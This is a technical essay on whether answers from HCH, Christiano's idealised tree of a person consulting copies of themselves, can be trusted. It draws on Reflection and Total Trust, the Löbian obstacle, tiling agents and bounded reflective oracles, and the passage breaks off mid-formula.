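# Can HCH be trusted? The search for an argument from the process of human deliberation

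## What HCH is and why its answers need a justification

HCH is an idealised model of what a person would conclude about a question if they could think it through with as much help as they liked from copies of themselves. While working on the question, the person can put further questions to these copies, each of whom can consult more copies in turn. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), introduced HCH in a January 2016 post, which he reposted on the forum LessWrong in November 2018 under his user name. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man, Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine to consult. Christiano offered this as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment"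 precisely, and added that it had plenty of problems.

### Considered judgment

Christiano had worked out the idea in an earlier essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*, hosted on the explanatory website Arbital. The essay begins with the idea that if a machine could find the right answer to any question, it could answer "What should the machine do?" and then do that. Nobody has a definition of "the right answer" that a machine could use, so Christiano used a person's considered judgment instead.

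In the definition, a person receives a question Q and has a few days to answer it. They may write programs, run experiments, talk to friends and call a black-box function J, which immediately returns an answer to any question. Write Rᴶ(Q) for the answer the person gives to Q when they can call J. If J = Rᴶ on every question, then J reflects the person's considered judgment, because more thought with access to J would not change any answer. The person, their surroundings and the few days are the same each time and only the question changes, so a copy deep inside the process is no wiser than the person who started it.

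If J may answer at random, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists. Without randomness, there may be none. Suppose a person passes the question they receive straight to J and returns the opposite of its yes or no. A J that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" doesn't satisfy the equation, but one that gives each answer half the time does. More than one J can satisfy the equation, and some of them may be bad.

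### How the work moves through the tree

A comment under paulfchristiano's post gives an example from mathematics. Hugh has to prove a conjecture. He cannot see how, but he can see that it would follow from three lemmas, A, B and C, so he asks HCH about each one separately. A copy of Hugh considers only A. He cannot prove it directly either, so he asks about three smaller lemmas, Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy given Aa finds a proof and sends it back. The copy given Ab might send back a disproof, and the copy given Ac might report that he made no progress. The copy working on A reads all three replies, then either writes his conclusion or asks new questions. The original Hugh combines the replies on A, B and C into his answer.

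Each copy answering one question is a node. In this form of the scheme, a node communicates only with the node that asked it a question and the nodes it asks. Copies in different branches may therefore waste effort by unknowingly proving the same lemma thousands of times. This limit also means that the original Hugh relies on work he never sees. If the proof of Aa has a gap and the copy one level up misses it, the gap becomes part of the answer on A.

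Other readers of the post asked how the recursion could end. If Hugh passes a question unchanged to the machine, so does every copy of him, and the question is passed on forever without anyone working on it. One remedy is for each node to ask only questions smaller than its own, in an ordering with no infinite descent. This takes some care even in a well-defined domain like chess. A person who judges a position by asking about the positions that follow it can return to the same position, because play can repeat. The answer may then take any value unless the person recognises the repetition as a draw.

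A budget also works for untidy questions. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that tested such schemes with human participants, gives each node a budget of further calls. A node that asks a question decides how much of its budget the new node may use, and gets back whatever is left over. If the total budget is finite, the tree is finite too. Full HCH is this scheme with an unlimited budget.

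The size of a bounded HCH depends on how long each node has to think, how many questions each node may ask, and how many levels the tree has. With b questions per node and d levels, the tree has 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ⁻¹ = (bᵈ − 1)/(b − 1) nodes. Ten questions per node and ten levels give 1,111,111,111 nodes, of which a billion are on the bottom level and answer without help.

One commenter asked what such a tree could do if every node had a day. paulfchristiano replied that it was in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity". He added that this depended on the human, that he was assuming a slightly stronger version of the model, and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter answered that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. No experiment supports the guess, which mainly shows how ambitious the idea is.

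A billion days is about three million years, far more time than Hugh could spend on a question alone. This answers an objection from the same thread, that HCH only gives Hugh the answer he would have reached alone, but faster. The definition stops a node's clock while it waits for replies, so the Hugh at the top gets the benefit of all that work within his single day. The tree also differs from one man thinking for three million years, because no node lasts longer than a day and whatever it learns is lost unless it goes into the reply.

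### Weak, strong and approximate versions

In weak HCH, a node passes questions down and gets answers back, and nothing else passes between nodes. Strong HCH, as Zhu (2018) describes it in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, also lets nodes send one another messages directly and read and write to a shared memory. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views. According to the FAQ, most people who wrote "HCH" meant the weak version, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one, which can mislead readers of the older discussions.

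The extra machinery matters because a weak node has to read everything it works on. One person can't sort a list of a million items if they have to read the whole list in fifteen minutes, the working time that Ought assumes. Pointers are labels that stand for a piece of data, and a node can pass them on without opening them. With pointers, the same person can direct the sorting while looking at a few items. A node can also hold a pointer to another node and send it a follow-up question. Recursion and pointers together can carry out any computation that a computer can. Ought's version avoids shared memory that any node can overwrite. This bears on trust because, as long as a node affects the rest of the tree only through its reply, its job has a simple description: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." If a node can change things far away in the tree, it is less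 clear what a conscientious person in that position should do.

No one can build either version, because no one has a perfect imitation of Hugh. Christiano therefore defined versions that a real system could run. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Two similar definitions replace P with a reinforcement learner (a program that learns by maximising a score) or a prediction market. None of these versions can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market it uses, and Christiano did not know whether they would be as capable.

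A system can also score well on tests without approximating the ideal. In the procedure described in Arbital's copy of the earlier essay, a predictor reads a log of questions and answers and predicts what comes after a new question. The machine returns that prediction 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it also has the person answer a training question, with the predictor's help, and adds the result to the log. Perfect predictions would make J equal to Rᴶ. But Christiano's first design drew the training questions at random from all possible files, nearly all of which are gibberish, so a predictor could be right 99.999% of the time and still be wrong on every question that makes sense. To fix this, he drew the training questions from the predictor's own forecast of what people and copies would ask it.

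Iterated amplification, Christiano's plan for training AI systems towards HCH, alternates two steps. In amplification, a person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model. This team is slower than the model alone but more capable. In distillation, developers train a new, faster model to imitate the team's answers, and copies of it assist the person in the next round. If the first model imitated the unaided person perfectly and every later imitation were perfect, nine more rounds would produce the answers of a ten-level HCH. Real imitation is imperfect, and Zhu cautions against imagining a tree of little humans inside the trained model, since only the team in the amplification step has that shape. The full plan also makes the model explain its reasoning to overseers, who penalise anything subversive. Whether the trained system deserves trust thus depends on whether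 HCH would give trustworthy answers and whether training keeps the model close enough to HCH.

### Why the answers need a justification

Even if the training works perfectly and a machine returns exactly what HCH would return, it remains open whether anyone should believe the answer. HCH is defined for any person, including a four-year-old. Christiano considered that case in the essay on Arbital and thought that a child's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. He saw a good chance that adults are different in kind, because they know to ask things like "How should I approach this question?" and have time within a few days to use the reply. That is a conjecture about people. Any argument for trusting HCH needs some such fact about the person at the nodes that is not true of small children.

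The argument is easy for a few questions, such as "Does White win from this position?" in chess. On White's turn, the person asks about each position that White could move to and answers "yes" if White wins from at least one of them. On Black's turn, White must win from every position that Black could move to. The person reports checkmates directly. If the answers about the later positions are right, so is the answer about the earlier one, and by induction the whole tree is right. This proof works because the person follows a known rule at every node. Nobody can write down such a rule for "How could I best get to the moon?" The person has to use their judgment at each node, and Ought says of its human worker that "her brain is a black box to us".

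People cannot check the answer by inspecting the whole tree either. An auditor who spent a day on each node of the ten-level tree would need the same three million years as the tree itself. Careful work at each node is not enough, since each node sees only its own question and the replies it receives. Ought points out that every worker may act sensibly on what they see while the computation as a whole goes wrong. Sometimes the final answer can be checked by itself, as with a complete formal proof. Advice on policy, or on what a powerful machine should do next, can rarely be checked this way, and these are the questions for which people would most want HCH.

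If we asked HCH whether it is reliable, the answer would come from the same person with the same blind spots. Christiano faced a similar circularity. His best case for the approximate systems was that they would be aligned with the human's enlightened judgment, "e.g. as evaluated by HCH", which gives no standard for judging HCH itself. He required that the human be "suitably prudent and wise" and conceded, as Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* words it, that HCH was "a pretty problematic model" with few competitors.

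Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, made the problem more precise in 2020 by comparing HCH with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them as more computation is done. A logical inductor provably trusts its later opinions more than its present ones, and Demski observed that HCH has no similar guarantee. HCH can be approached in stages, from a human consulting a human to a human consulting a human who consults a human, and Demski hoped for "some kind of trust-in-the-process argument which works under plausible assumptions" for these stages. Such an argument would justify relying on the answers because of properties of the steps that produce them, without anyone checking each answer. Demski did not have one, but he suggested an assumption about how people handle inconsistencies in their own answers and left open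 whether it would be enough.

What would count as success depends on what one takes HCH to be. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, separated three readings. One treats HCH as a philosophical account of enlightened judgment, to be tested against intuitions about such judgment, for instance that it draws on many perspectives or that it answers the question. The second intuition may not hold, because a thoroughly altruistic person at a node might ignore a minor question and send back whatever information would do the most good. Another reading treats HCH as a blueprint for an alignment scheme. People who read it this way assume that HCH is worth building and study how closely a real system could match it and what that would require.

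HCH can also be read as a model of computation, with the human as its basic operation. On this third reading, the natural question is which problems the tree can solve. Ought's result about pointers belongs here, but it doesn't show that HCH can be trusted, because a tree that can carry out any computation can carry out harmful ones. Demski's question is about a claim that belongs to the first reading, that HCH's answers deserve the person's acceptance, but his method comes from the third. He treats HCH as a computation and looks for a property of the human, more exact than "reasonable" or "intelligent", from which that claim would follow.

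## What it means to trust a process of reasoning

Suppose Hugh spends Monday to Friday working out whether a bridge design is safe, and writes down a probability every evening. Someone who says they trust his work could mean four things. They may mean that they have checked Friday's answer, for example by loading a scale model of the bridge. They may think that Friday's answer deserves more trust than Monday's, although nobody has checked either. They may think the same of every evening's answer compared with the one before. Or they may mean that Hugh's method is reliable, meaning that it gives the right answer about most bridges, whatever anyone thinks of it.

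A person can hold some of these views and reject others. Hugh may know from experience that he usually falls for a clever shortcut by Wednesday and gives it up by Friday. He then has good reason to prefer his Friday opinion to his Monday one, but not his Wednesday opinion to his Tuesday one. In HCH, each step adds a level of copies instead of a day. Full HCH has no next step, because a person who consults HCH is still HCH.

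Anyone who acted on HCH's answers would need them to be reliable. A proof that a reasoner trusts its own later opinions doesn't establish this, because a reasoner can endorse a worthless process. Suppose a woman is sure that her almanac forecasts rain correctly nine times in ten. It forecasts rain for half of all days, so before she opens it her probability of rain is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. After she reads it, her probability is 0.9 or 0.1. Her opinions are consistent, and she always expects to gain by reading it. But if it rains on half of all days and the forecasts have nothing to do with the weather, she will gladly pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the forecast is right, expecting to gain 10 cents each time but losing 30 on average. She can't discover her mistake just by checking that her opinions are consistent. Hugh could be in the same position with his copies,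 since they share his opinion of his own judgment.

### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a strict standard for trust in one's own later opinions, which he called Reflection. Write P₀ for a person's probabilities now and P₁ for their probabilities at some later time. As Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets it out, the principle is

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

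Hugh's current probability for A, conditional on his later giving it probability r, should be r. His current probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities he might later have, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. If on Monday he thinks he is equally likely to be 90% or 40% confident in the bridge by Friday, he should already be 65% confident.

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to a person but together guarantee a loss. Suppose Hugh violates Reflection by being only 50% confident in A on the supposition that he will be 80% confident in it tomorrow. Today a bookmaker pays him 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true, and the sale is void if his confidence tomorrow is not 80%. If it is 80%, the bookmaker sells the ticket back to him for 80 cents, and Hugh loses 30 cents whether or not A is true.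 A side bet makes him lose even if his confidence is not 80%. For example, if he thinks he has an even chance of reaching 80%, he will accept an even-odds bet of 15 cents that he will reach it, and he then loses 15 cents overall in every case.

A sensible person would refuse to follow the principle in some simple cases. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain to take it tonight knows that she will have this confidence tomorrow. Under Reflection, she should be 99% confident now, which is absurd. William Talbott gave an example that involves only ordinary forgetting. A man eating spaghetti knows that he will forget this dinner and remember only that he has spaghetti one evening in ten. He will then assign a probability of 10% to having eaten spaghetti tonight. Under Reflection, he should assign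 it 10% now, while he is still eating it.

An example from Patrick Maher comes closer to HCH, where a node reads what others write. Persi, a magician, is so eloquent that you will believe with certainty whatever he tells you about a coin toss. You are 90% sure that he knows how the coin landed and think he is guessing otherwise. Given that he is going to convince you it landed heads, your probability for heads should be 95%, which is 90% for the cases where he knows plus half of the remaining 10%. Reflection would require 100%. A persuasive reply from a copy could have the same effect on Hugh.

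Briggs keeps Reflection for people who meet two conditions. They must be certain that they will update by conditionalisation, which means that after learning E they will give A the probability they now give it supposing E is true. They must also be certain that whatever they think they have learned will be true. With some idealising assumptions, such as perfect knowledge of one's own present opinions, Reflection then follows from the laws of probability. The cases of the forgotten dinner and LSQ don't count against this restricted principle, because each falls outside its conditions. The man who forgets his dinner fails to update properly. The woman on LSQ also fails to update properly if the drug makes her more confident than her evidence warrants, and she fails the second condition if it makes her believe false evidence.

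Hardly anyone can be certain of such things, so Briggs also gives a version with a correction:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ.

Dᵣ is the amount by which the person expects r to exceed what their later evidence will support. For Persi's listener, Dᵣ is 0.05. For someone who is about to take LSQ and now gives flying a probability of 0.001, Dᵣ is 0.989 and the formula gives 0.001. Briggs proves the formula from the probability calculus alone, so it holds for any coherent person, however large Dᵣ is. An argument for trusting HCH would have to show that the corresponding correction is small for Hugh and his copies.

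A correction of zero can mislead, because Dᵣ may be zero either when the person expects to reason well or when they expect to reason badly but cannot guess in which direction. In the second case, errors upward and downward cancel in the average, which Briggs calls "something of a lucky evidential coincidence". Hugh might likewise satisfy Reflection towards HCH even though he expects it to reason badly.

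The woman who expects to take LSQ can lose money to a Dutch book. A bookmaker buys a ticket on her flying from her for a tenth of a cent today and sells it back to her for 99 cents tomorrow. Briggs thinks this exposes self-doubt rather than incoherence. It is incoherent to believe both A and its opposite, but a person who suspects that they do, or will, may be right. On this account, a failure of self-trust is sometimes the correct response to one's own weaknesses, and an argument for HCH that removed the doubt without removing the weakness would be a poor one.

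Van Fraassen (1995) continued to defend Reflection. He observed that most of the counterexamples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would rob him of his judgment. He generalised the principle and argued for it again, this time without Dutch books. He also argued that anyone who conditionalises will satisfy Reflection. According to Briggs, Jonathan Weisberg found that this last argument confuses the opinions a person might in fact come to hold with those they think they might come to hold. These can differ because someone who is about to reason perfectly may still doubt that they will.

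### Letting the expert decide

Reflection also fails in cases that don't involve drugs or memory loss. Suppose Hugh is 50% confident that the bridge is safe. He can consult an engineer who will be 90% confident that it is safe if it is, and 80% confident that it is unsafe if it is not. Hugh knows this about her, but she is unsure of it herself. If he learns that she is 90% confident that the bridge is safe, he can infer that it is, so his own confidence rises to 100%. He therefore violates Reflection, which would require 90%, even though she is plainly worth consulting.

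Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts modest, because they are less than certain that their opinions are the expert ones. No one can satisfy Reflection towards an expert who might be modest. Dorst and colleagues propose a weaker standard, Total Trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

E_Hugh(X | E_expert(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

E stands for expected value, the average of the values X might take, weighted by their probabilities. The condition means that if Hugh learns only that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, his own estimate becomes at least t. Applying the condition to −X shows that if he learns only that the expert's estimate is at most t, his own becomes at most t. The condition does not require his estimate to equal the expert's.

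Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust holds exactly when Hugh would rather let the expert make any decision for him, using her probabilities, than make it himself using his own. In the bridge case, suppose the decision is a bet that wins a dollar if it is right about the bridge and loses a dollar if it is wrong. If Hugh bets on his own, he expects to gain nothing on either side. The engineer always gives the true answer the higher probability, so he expects to win a dollar if she places the bet.

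If Hugh instead relies on a man who gives only 20% to the truth, whichever it is, the man will always back the wrong side, and Hugh expects to lose a dollar by letting him choose. Total Trust fails here too, because when this man gives the bridge at least an 80% chance of being safe, Hugh knows that it is unsafe. But a popular repair of Reflection, on which Hugh adopts the opinions the expert would have after learning what the expert's own opinions are, would allow Hugh to trust this man.

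Part of the proof shows that wherever Total Trust fails, there is some decision that Hugh would not hand over to the expert. Suppose it fails, so that Hugh expects some gamble to pay only $8 when the expert values it at $10 or more. Now let the expert choose between the gamble and a sure payment a fraction below $10. The expert takes the gamble in just those cases, and Hugh then expects $8, when he could have had almost $10 by choosing the sure payment himself.

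The "expert" may also be a person's own later self. Dorst and colleagues consider someone who faces one decision today and another tomorrow, with the option not to bet in each. Some such pair of decisions guarantees a loss if and only if the person does not totally trust tomorrow's opinions. Assuming that a person avoids certain Dutch books can therefore imply something about whom they trust.

Trust can also be limited to some questions. You might trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about share prices. *Local Trust*, an essay on the same theory, gives an example in which you think rain 40% likely and a forecaster, Alice, announces 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. Learning that she is at least 75% confident of rain raises your probability to 75%, but learning that she said exactly 75% raises it only to 70%. These figures are consistent if rain is certain whenever she says 100%, and she says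 so in one of every six cases where she is at least 75% confident. According to *Local Trust*, you should let her bet on rain for you if you must decide before hearing the forecast. After hearing it, you do better by correcting her 75% to 70%. Hugh could likewise trust HCH on mathematics but not on politics, or prefer its advice to his own first opinion and still adjust that advice after reading it.

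Total Trust connects trust in each step with trust in the final state. Suppose Hugh totally trusts himself with one level of copies, and is certain that this one-level version would totally trust a two-level version. The one-level version then expects that letting the two-level version decide is at least as good as taking any fixed option. Hugh knows this, so by Total Trust he expects the same. The reasoning extends to three levels, or to ten, as long as he is certain at the start that each level trusts the next. If trust may fall short by up to a cent at each step, the total shortfall may reach ten cents over ten steps. However, this argument only establishes what Hugh expects, and he could be mistaken, just as the woman who totally trusts the almanac could be.

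### Why proof does not settle the matter

Hugh might hope for a proof, not just an expectation, that the later reasoner will be right. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined that hope in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered an agent that acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action meets its goal. Suppose the goal is safety, and the agent is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms.

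The agent can show that the successor will only do b if T proves "b is safe". To approve of the successor, it has to infer "b is safe" from "T proves that b is safe". It has to do this for every b, because it cannot foresee which proofs the successor will find. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this inference. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem for any logical system at least as powerful as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system proves "if X is provable, then X", it also proves X.

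So T can prove "if S is provable in T, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. If T could prove this for every statement, it could prove it for 0 = 1, and would therefore prove 0 = 1. A consistent agent can therefore approve a successor's action only if its own axioms already prove the action safe, and it has to find that proof itself. This removes most of the reason for having a successor. Adding the axiom that T is sound would let the agent accept a successor that uses T, but that successor would face the same difficulty with its own successor, and each generation would have to reason from weaker axioms than its parent.

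*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) finds that it is not enough to let the agent act on a proof that safety is provable, as well as on a proof of safety. The agent may prove that an action is either safe or provably safe without being able to prove either one separately. It then has no proof that lets it act, even though both possibilities are favorable.

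The difficulty also arises in formal models of ordinary belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem from three common assumptions about a believer, given sentences that refer to the believer's own beliefs. The assumptions are that the believer accepts what follows from their beliefs, believes that they hold each of their beliefs, and believes whatever the logic proves. As a result, several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent, and the paper proposes two replacements that avoid this.

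Hugh doesn't work from fixed axioms, so none of this rules out a good argument for HCH. But it does count against a short one: "I accept only sound reasoning, my copies reason as I do, so what they conclude is true." In the first premise, Hugh asserts that his own reasoning is sound, and no consistent system of the kind Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied can prove that about itself.

Later work has mostly moved from proof to probability, so that an agent only has to expect its successor to choose well, not prove that it never errs. Stuart Armstrong had already pointed out that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. The paper studies versions of updateless decision theory,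 in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations.

*Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for co-workers on the problem, explains these results in terms of properties that "tile". A property tiles if an agent is guaranteed not to modify it away when both the agent and its successor have it. An agent that trusts itself has no reason to make harmful changes, so the work is mainly to find conditions for trust. According to a reply in *Seeking Collaborators*, probabilistic results may be strong enough for this, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions" than the attempts to get round Löb's theorem.

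The results still depend on strong assumptions. *Understanding Trust* treats self-modification as a special class of action whose effects the agent knows with certainty. Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, lets any action disrupt the agent's computation with a probability that the agent estimates. In his January 2026 *Understanding Trust project update*, he calls this an incremental improvement. A set of research notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, drops the assumption that the agent knows exactly what its later self will judge best. Any error in that knowledge weakens the conclusion by the same amount, so full trust requires the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns. Hugh knows his copies well, but he cannot predict what they will conclude about a question he has not thought through.

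Demski's next question is closer to HCH. *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a research project in which one logical inductor stands for human scientific and philosophical progress and another for the progress of AI. The aim is to find out when one should trust the other. The profile reports no answer.

### Three tests for an argument about HCH

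An argument for trusting HCH must not assume that its outputs are good. The premise "each copy answers well if its helpers do" is harmless in chess, because anyone can verify it from the rule the person follows, but on a question of policy it may assume everything in dispute. "Hugh totally trusts the next level" has the same fault, since the argument is supposed to establish that trust. Premises about conduct, such as what Hugh does when two replies contradict each other, are safer.

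The argument must also hold for a finite tree. Anyone who builds something like HCH will stop at some level, and each node will have limited time. A proof that errors vanish as the number of levels grows does not limit the error of a tree with ten levels. Hugh needs a bound for a tree of stated size, such as the most he should expect to lose by letting ten levels decide for him. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors describes a process that never ends, so an argument modelled on it would need extra work to give such a bound.

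Finally, researchers must be able to check the assumptions on a real person. Nobody can run full HCH, so the assumptions should concern a single node, meaning one person with limited time and some replies to read. Christiano's requirement that the human be "suitably prudent and wise" does not specify what an unsuitable person would do differently. The assumption that people eventually notice their mistakes can't be checked either, because no experiment of finite length could refute it. A testable assumption would be that, within a day, the person notices nine in ten contradictions between the replies they receive, though this may well be false.

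## Why the theorem does not carry over to HCH

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements each day, in such a way that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited amount. Its self-trust theorem compares one day's probabilities with a later day's. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later give a statement a probability above p, the inductor's present probability for that statement is at least about p, with an error that shrinks to zero as the days pass. HCH is a tree of people, so it has no obvious counterpart to these days. Demski dealt with this by translating HCH into mathematics closely related to logical induction. In his translation, a whole HCH tree, however large, takes up a single day, so there is no later day to compare it with, as the theorem requires.

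### HCH as a program that consults an oracle

Two programs that try to predict each other can get stuck. If A runs B to find out what B will output, and B runs A for the same reason, neither ever finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, let programs ask an oracle instead. Their oracle is an imaginary device O that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" The programs output 0 or 1, may toss coins, and may put questions to O themselves. An oracle is reflective if it meets these conditions:

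- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random, in any proportion.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists. This is possible because O can randomise. Otherwise, a program could ask O about itself and then do the opposite of what O predicted.

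Demski describes HCH as a program of this kind. It simulates Hugh and lets him consult the oracle, but only about what a simulated Hugh with the same access would answer. Although the oracle only answers yes or no, the program can use it to recover a written reply. If the reply is a string of zeros and ones, the program asks whether the probability that the first digit is 1 is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1,024. The program then tosses a coin with that bias to choose the digit, and repeats the process for the next one. The oracle is accurate only about what the copies would write, so if every copy of Hugh would give the same wrong answer about the bridge, even a perfect oracle returns that answer.

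An unlimited reflective oracle would make Hugh far too powerful, because he could ask it for the output of any program, however long the program takes to run. Demski therefore uses a bounded reflective oracle, which limits how long each program can run and how many further calls can follow from one question. The time limit corresponds to Hugh's single day, and the call limit to the budget that each node divides among its questions. The translation also works in reverse, because Hugh can carry out a program's steps by hand and ask a copy to do the same whenever the program calls the oracle.

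*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, a forum post, explains why limiting each program's running time is not enough. Take a program that receives a number n and runs some very long computation for n steps. If the computation has not finished, the program asks the oracle what it would output given 2ⁿ instead. Writing 2ⁿ in binary takes only n + 1 digits, so no single program runs for long. But starting from n = 10, the next program in the chain covers 1,024 steps, and the one after that covers 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. The post therefore forbids any program from giving the programs it asks about a larger allowance than its own. Only finitely many questions then matter, and the post argues that a consistent set of answers exists. Its author said the results took about two hours' work, and a commenter thought the existence proof was not yet rigorous but would probably go through.

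### Learning to use the oracle

Someone who has an oracle still has to work out what to ask it. Bounded oracle induction, a 2018 variant of logical induction, learns this from experience. It runs many programs called traders, each a strategy for using the oracle to answer questions. Every day, each trader divides one dollar among the ways the world might be. If the world turns out to be x, the trader gets back T(x)/P(x) dollars, where T(x) is the part of its dollar it placed on x and P(x) is the whole market's probability for x.

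Suppose the market gives a lemma a probability of 50%, and a trader bets 80 cents that it is true and 20 cents that it is false. If the lemma is true, the trader gets back $0.80/0.5 = $1.60 and gains 60 cents. If it is false, the trader gets back 40 cents and loses 60. A trader that copies the market always gets its dollar back.

Apart from a small share spread evenly over all possibilities, the market's probabilities are a weighted average of what the traders propose. Each trader has many versions, with budgets of 1, 2, 3 dollars and so on, and the version with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2⁻ᵇ. A version stops betting and copies the market once another day of losses could take it past its budget. When a trader is three dollars down, only its versions with budgets of four dollars or more still bet, and together they have an eighth of its original weight. A separate program supplies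 the feedback by proving statements, which rules out some possible worlds. A loss counts against a budget if it occurs in any world not yet ruled out.

A trader can also query the oracle for the market's own probabilities. It may accept them with small corrections or work everything out from scratch. Since those probabilities depend on what the traders do, the oracle has to supply probabilities that stay the same when the traders have access to them. By the definition of HCH, Hugh's answers must meet the same condition.

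The betting game doesn't reward traders for reporting their beliefs accurately. Suppose a trader's evidence makes the lemma 80% likely while the market's price is 50%. The trader expects to gain 36 cents by betting 80 cents on the lemma and 20 cents against it, but 60 cents by betting the whole dollar on the lemma. Betting the whole dollar moves the price in the right direction but doesn't show how likely the trader thinks the lemma is. But in HCH, Hugh reads each copy's reply as that copy's honest opinion.

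The follow-up post *Oracle Induction Proofs* proves the main guarantee, that no trader within the time limit can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The proof combines all the traders into one "supertrader". If any single trader could win without limit, so could the supertrader, because it includes a fixed share of that trader. But the supertrader can gain at most 2⁻ᵗ dollars on day t, or no more than one dollar in total.

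Logical inductors have many other useful properties, and bounded oracle induction may not have all of them. A typical proof describes a trader that would make unlimited profits if the inductor lacked the property. Almost all of these traders also work in the new setting, but only because they never risk more than a dollar a day. Two traders, as currently defined, don't meet that condition: one from a theorem about staying unbiased when feedback arrives, and one from a theorem about conditional probabilities. The 2018 proposal includes a conjecture that suitable replacements exist, in which case bounded oracle induction would have all of these properties. *Oracle Induction Proofs* does not address the conjecture, which still appears to be unproved. Self-trust is not one of the two exceptions, but *Oracle Induction Proofs* doesn't prove it separately.

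In bounded oracle induction, the market and its traders can consult each other. The rule in *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* is n₁ ≤ n₀, where n₀ is the caller's allowance and n₁ is the allowance of the program it asks about, so two programs with equal allowances can each ask about the other. *Oracle Induction Proofs* also adds up the running times and finds an oracle strong enough for every call that the market and its traders make. One reader of Demski's comparison doubted that a trader could consult the market, because the reader took a bounded oracle to answer only about programs that use smaller oracles, and the market is not smaller than its own traders. This objection would be serious if each program had to pass on less than its own allowance, as nodes do in a budgeted HCH when they share out a finite budget. The budget in that tree shrinks at every level, so its nodes can't consult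 each other in a circle as the market and its traders do.

### A single moment of deliberation

Within a single day, the market's answer to one question can draw on its own answers to a series of others, as Hugh's answer draws on those of his copies. HCH therefore corresponds to one day of the market, and Demski calls it a "freeze-frame" of deliberation. All of the more than a billion nodes in a ten-level tree start with a Hugh who has the same knowledge and habits.

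From day to day, new proofs show which bets were good, and traders that have lost too much drop out of the market. HCH does not change in this way. Suppose it approves a thousand bridge designs and forty of the bridges collapse. It will approach the next design exactly as it approached the first, unless Hugh mentions the collapses in his question. If he does, the copies can take them into account, but nothing makes them give less weight to the kind of reasoning that failed. Whether they do depends on habits Hugh already had.

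The self-trust theorem also requires the inductor to have opinions about its own later opinions. If these are systematically wrong, traders can profit by betting against them until the inductor corrects them. Hugh may have opinions about what HCH would tell him, but nothing in HCH tracks whether they are right.

HCH has no later state for Hugh to trust, either, because HCH consulting HCH is still HCH. Comparing HCH with itself can't show any improvement, and the result would be the same if Hugh were a four-year-old.

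Hugh could try to get round this by having his copies do a logical inductor's calculations by hand. The theorem would apply to the inductor, but the answers would come from its traders rather than from Hugh's considered judgment. Demski does not know how to use logical induction to define a more thoughtful version of a particular person. Building HCH only requires knowing how Hugh answers questions, but running his thinking forward as a logical inductor would also require knowing how his beliefs are structured.

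A logical inductor's guarantee depends on how its probabilities change from day to day, so a reasoner whose probabilities never change can't have it. The inductor's probabilities settle towards final values, but a reasoner who used those final values every day would not be a logical inductor, because some trader could make unlimited profits against it. Demski found this result puzzling but far from damning, and he mentioned unpublished work on a weaker criterion that constant probabilities can meet.

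### Climbing one level at a time

HCH has something like a sequence of days if Hugh approaches it in stages, as Demski suggested. Let H₀ be Hugh without help, H₁ be Hugh consulting copies of H₀, and Hₙ₊₁ be Hugh consulting copies of Hₙ. An argument like the one for logical inductors would have to show that each stage totally trusts the next, so that Hₙ would rather let Hₙ₊₁ make any decision than make it itself. Hugh would also have to be certain of this from the start.

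There is some reason to think that a further stage can't hurt. Hugh at stage n + 1 can always put his whole question to Hₙ and copy the reply, so he only does worse if he changes replies that he should have left alone. Suppose he corrects a fraction c of the wrong replies and spoils a fraction s of the right ones. If Hₙ is right with probability r, then Hₙ₊₁ is right with probability

r(1 − s) + (1 − r)c.

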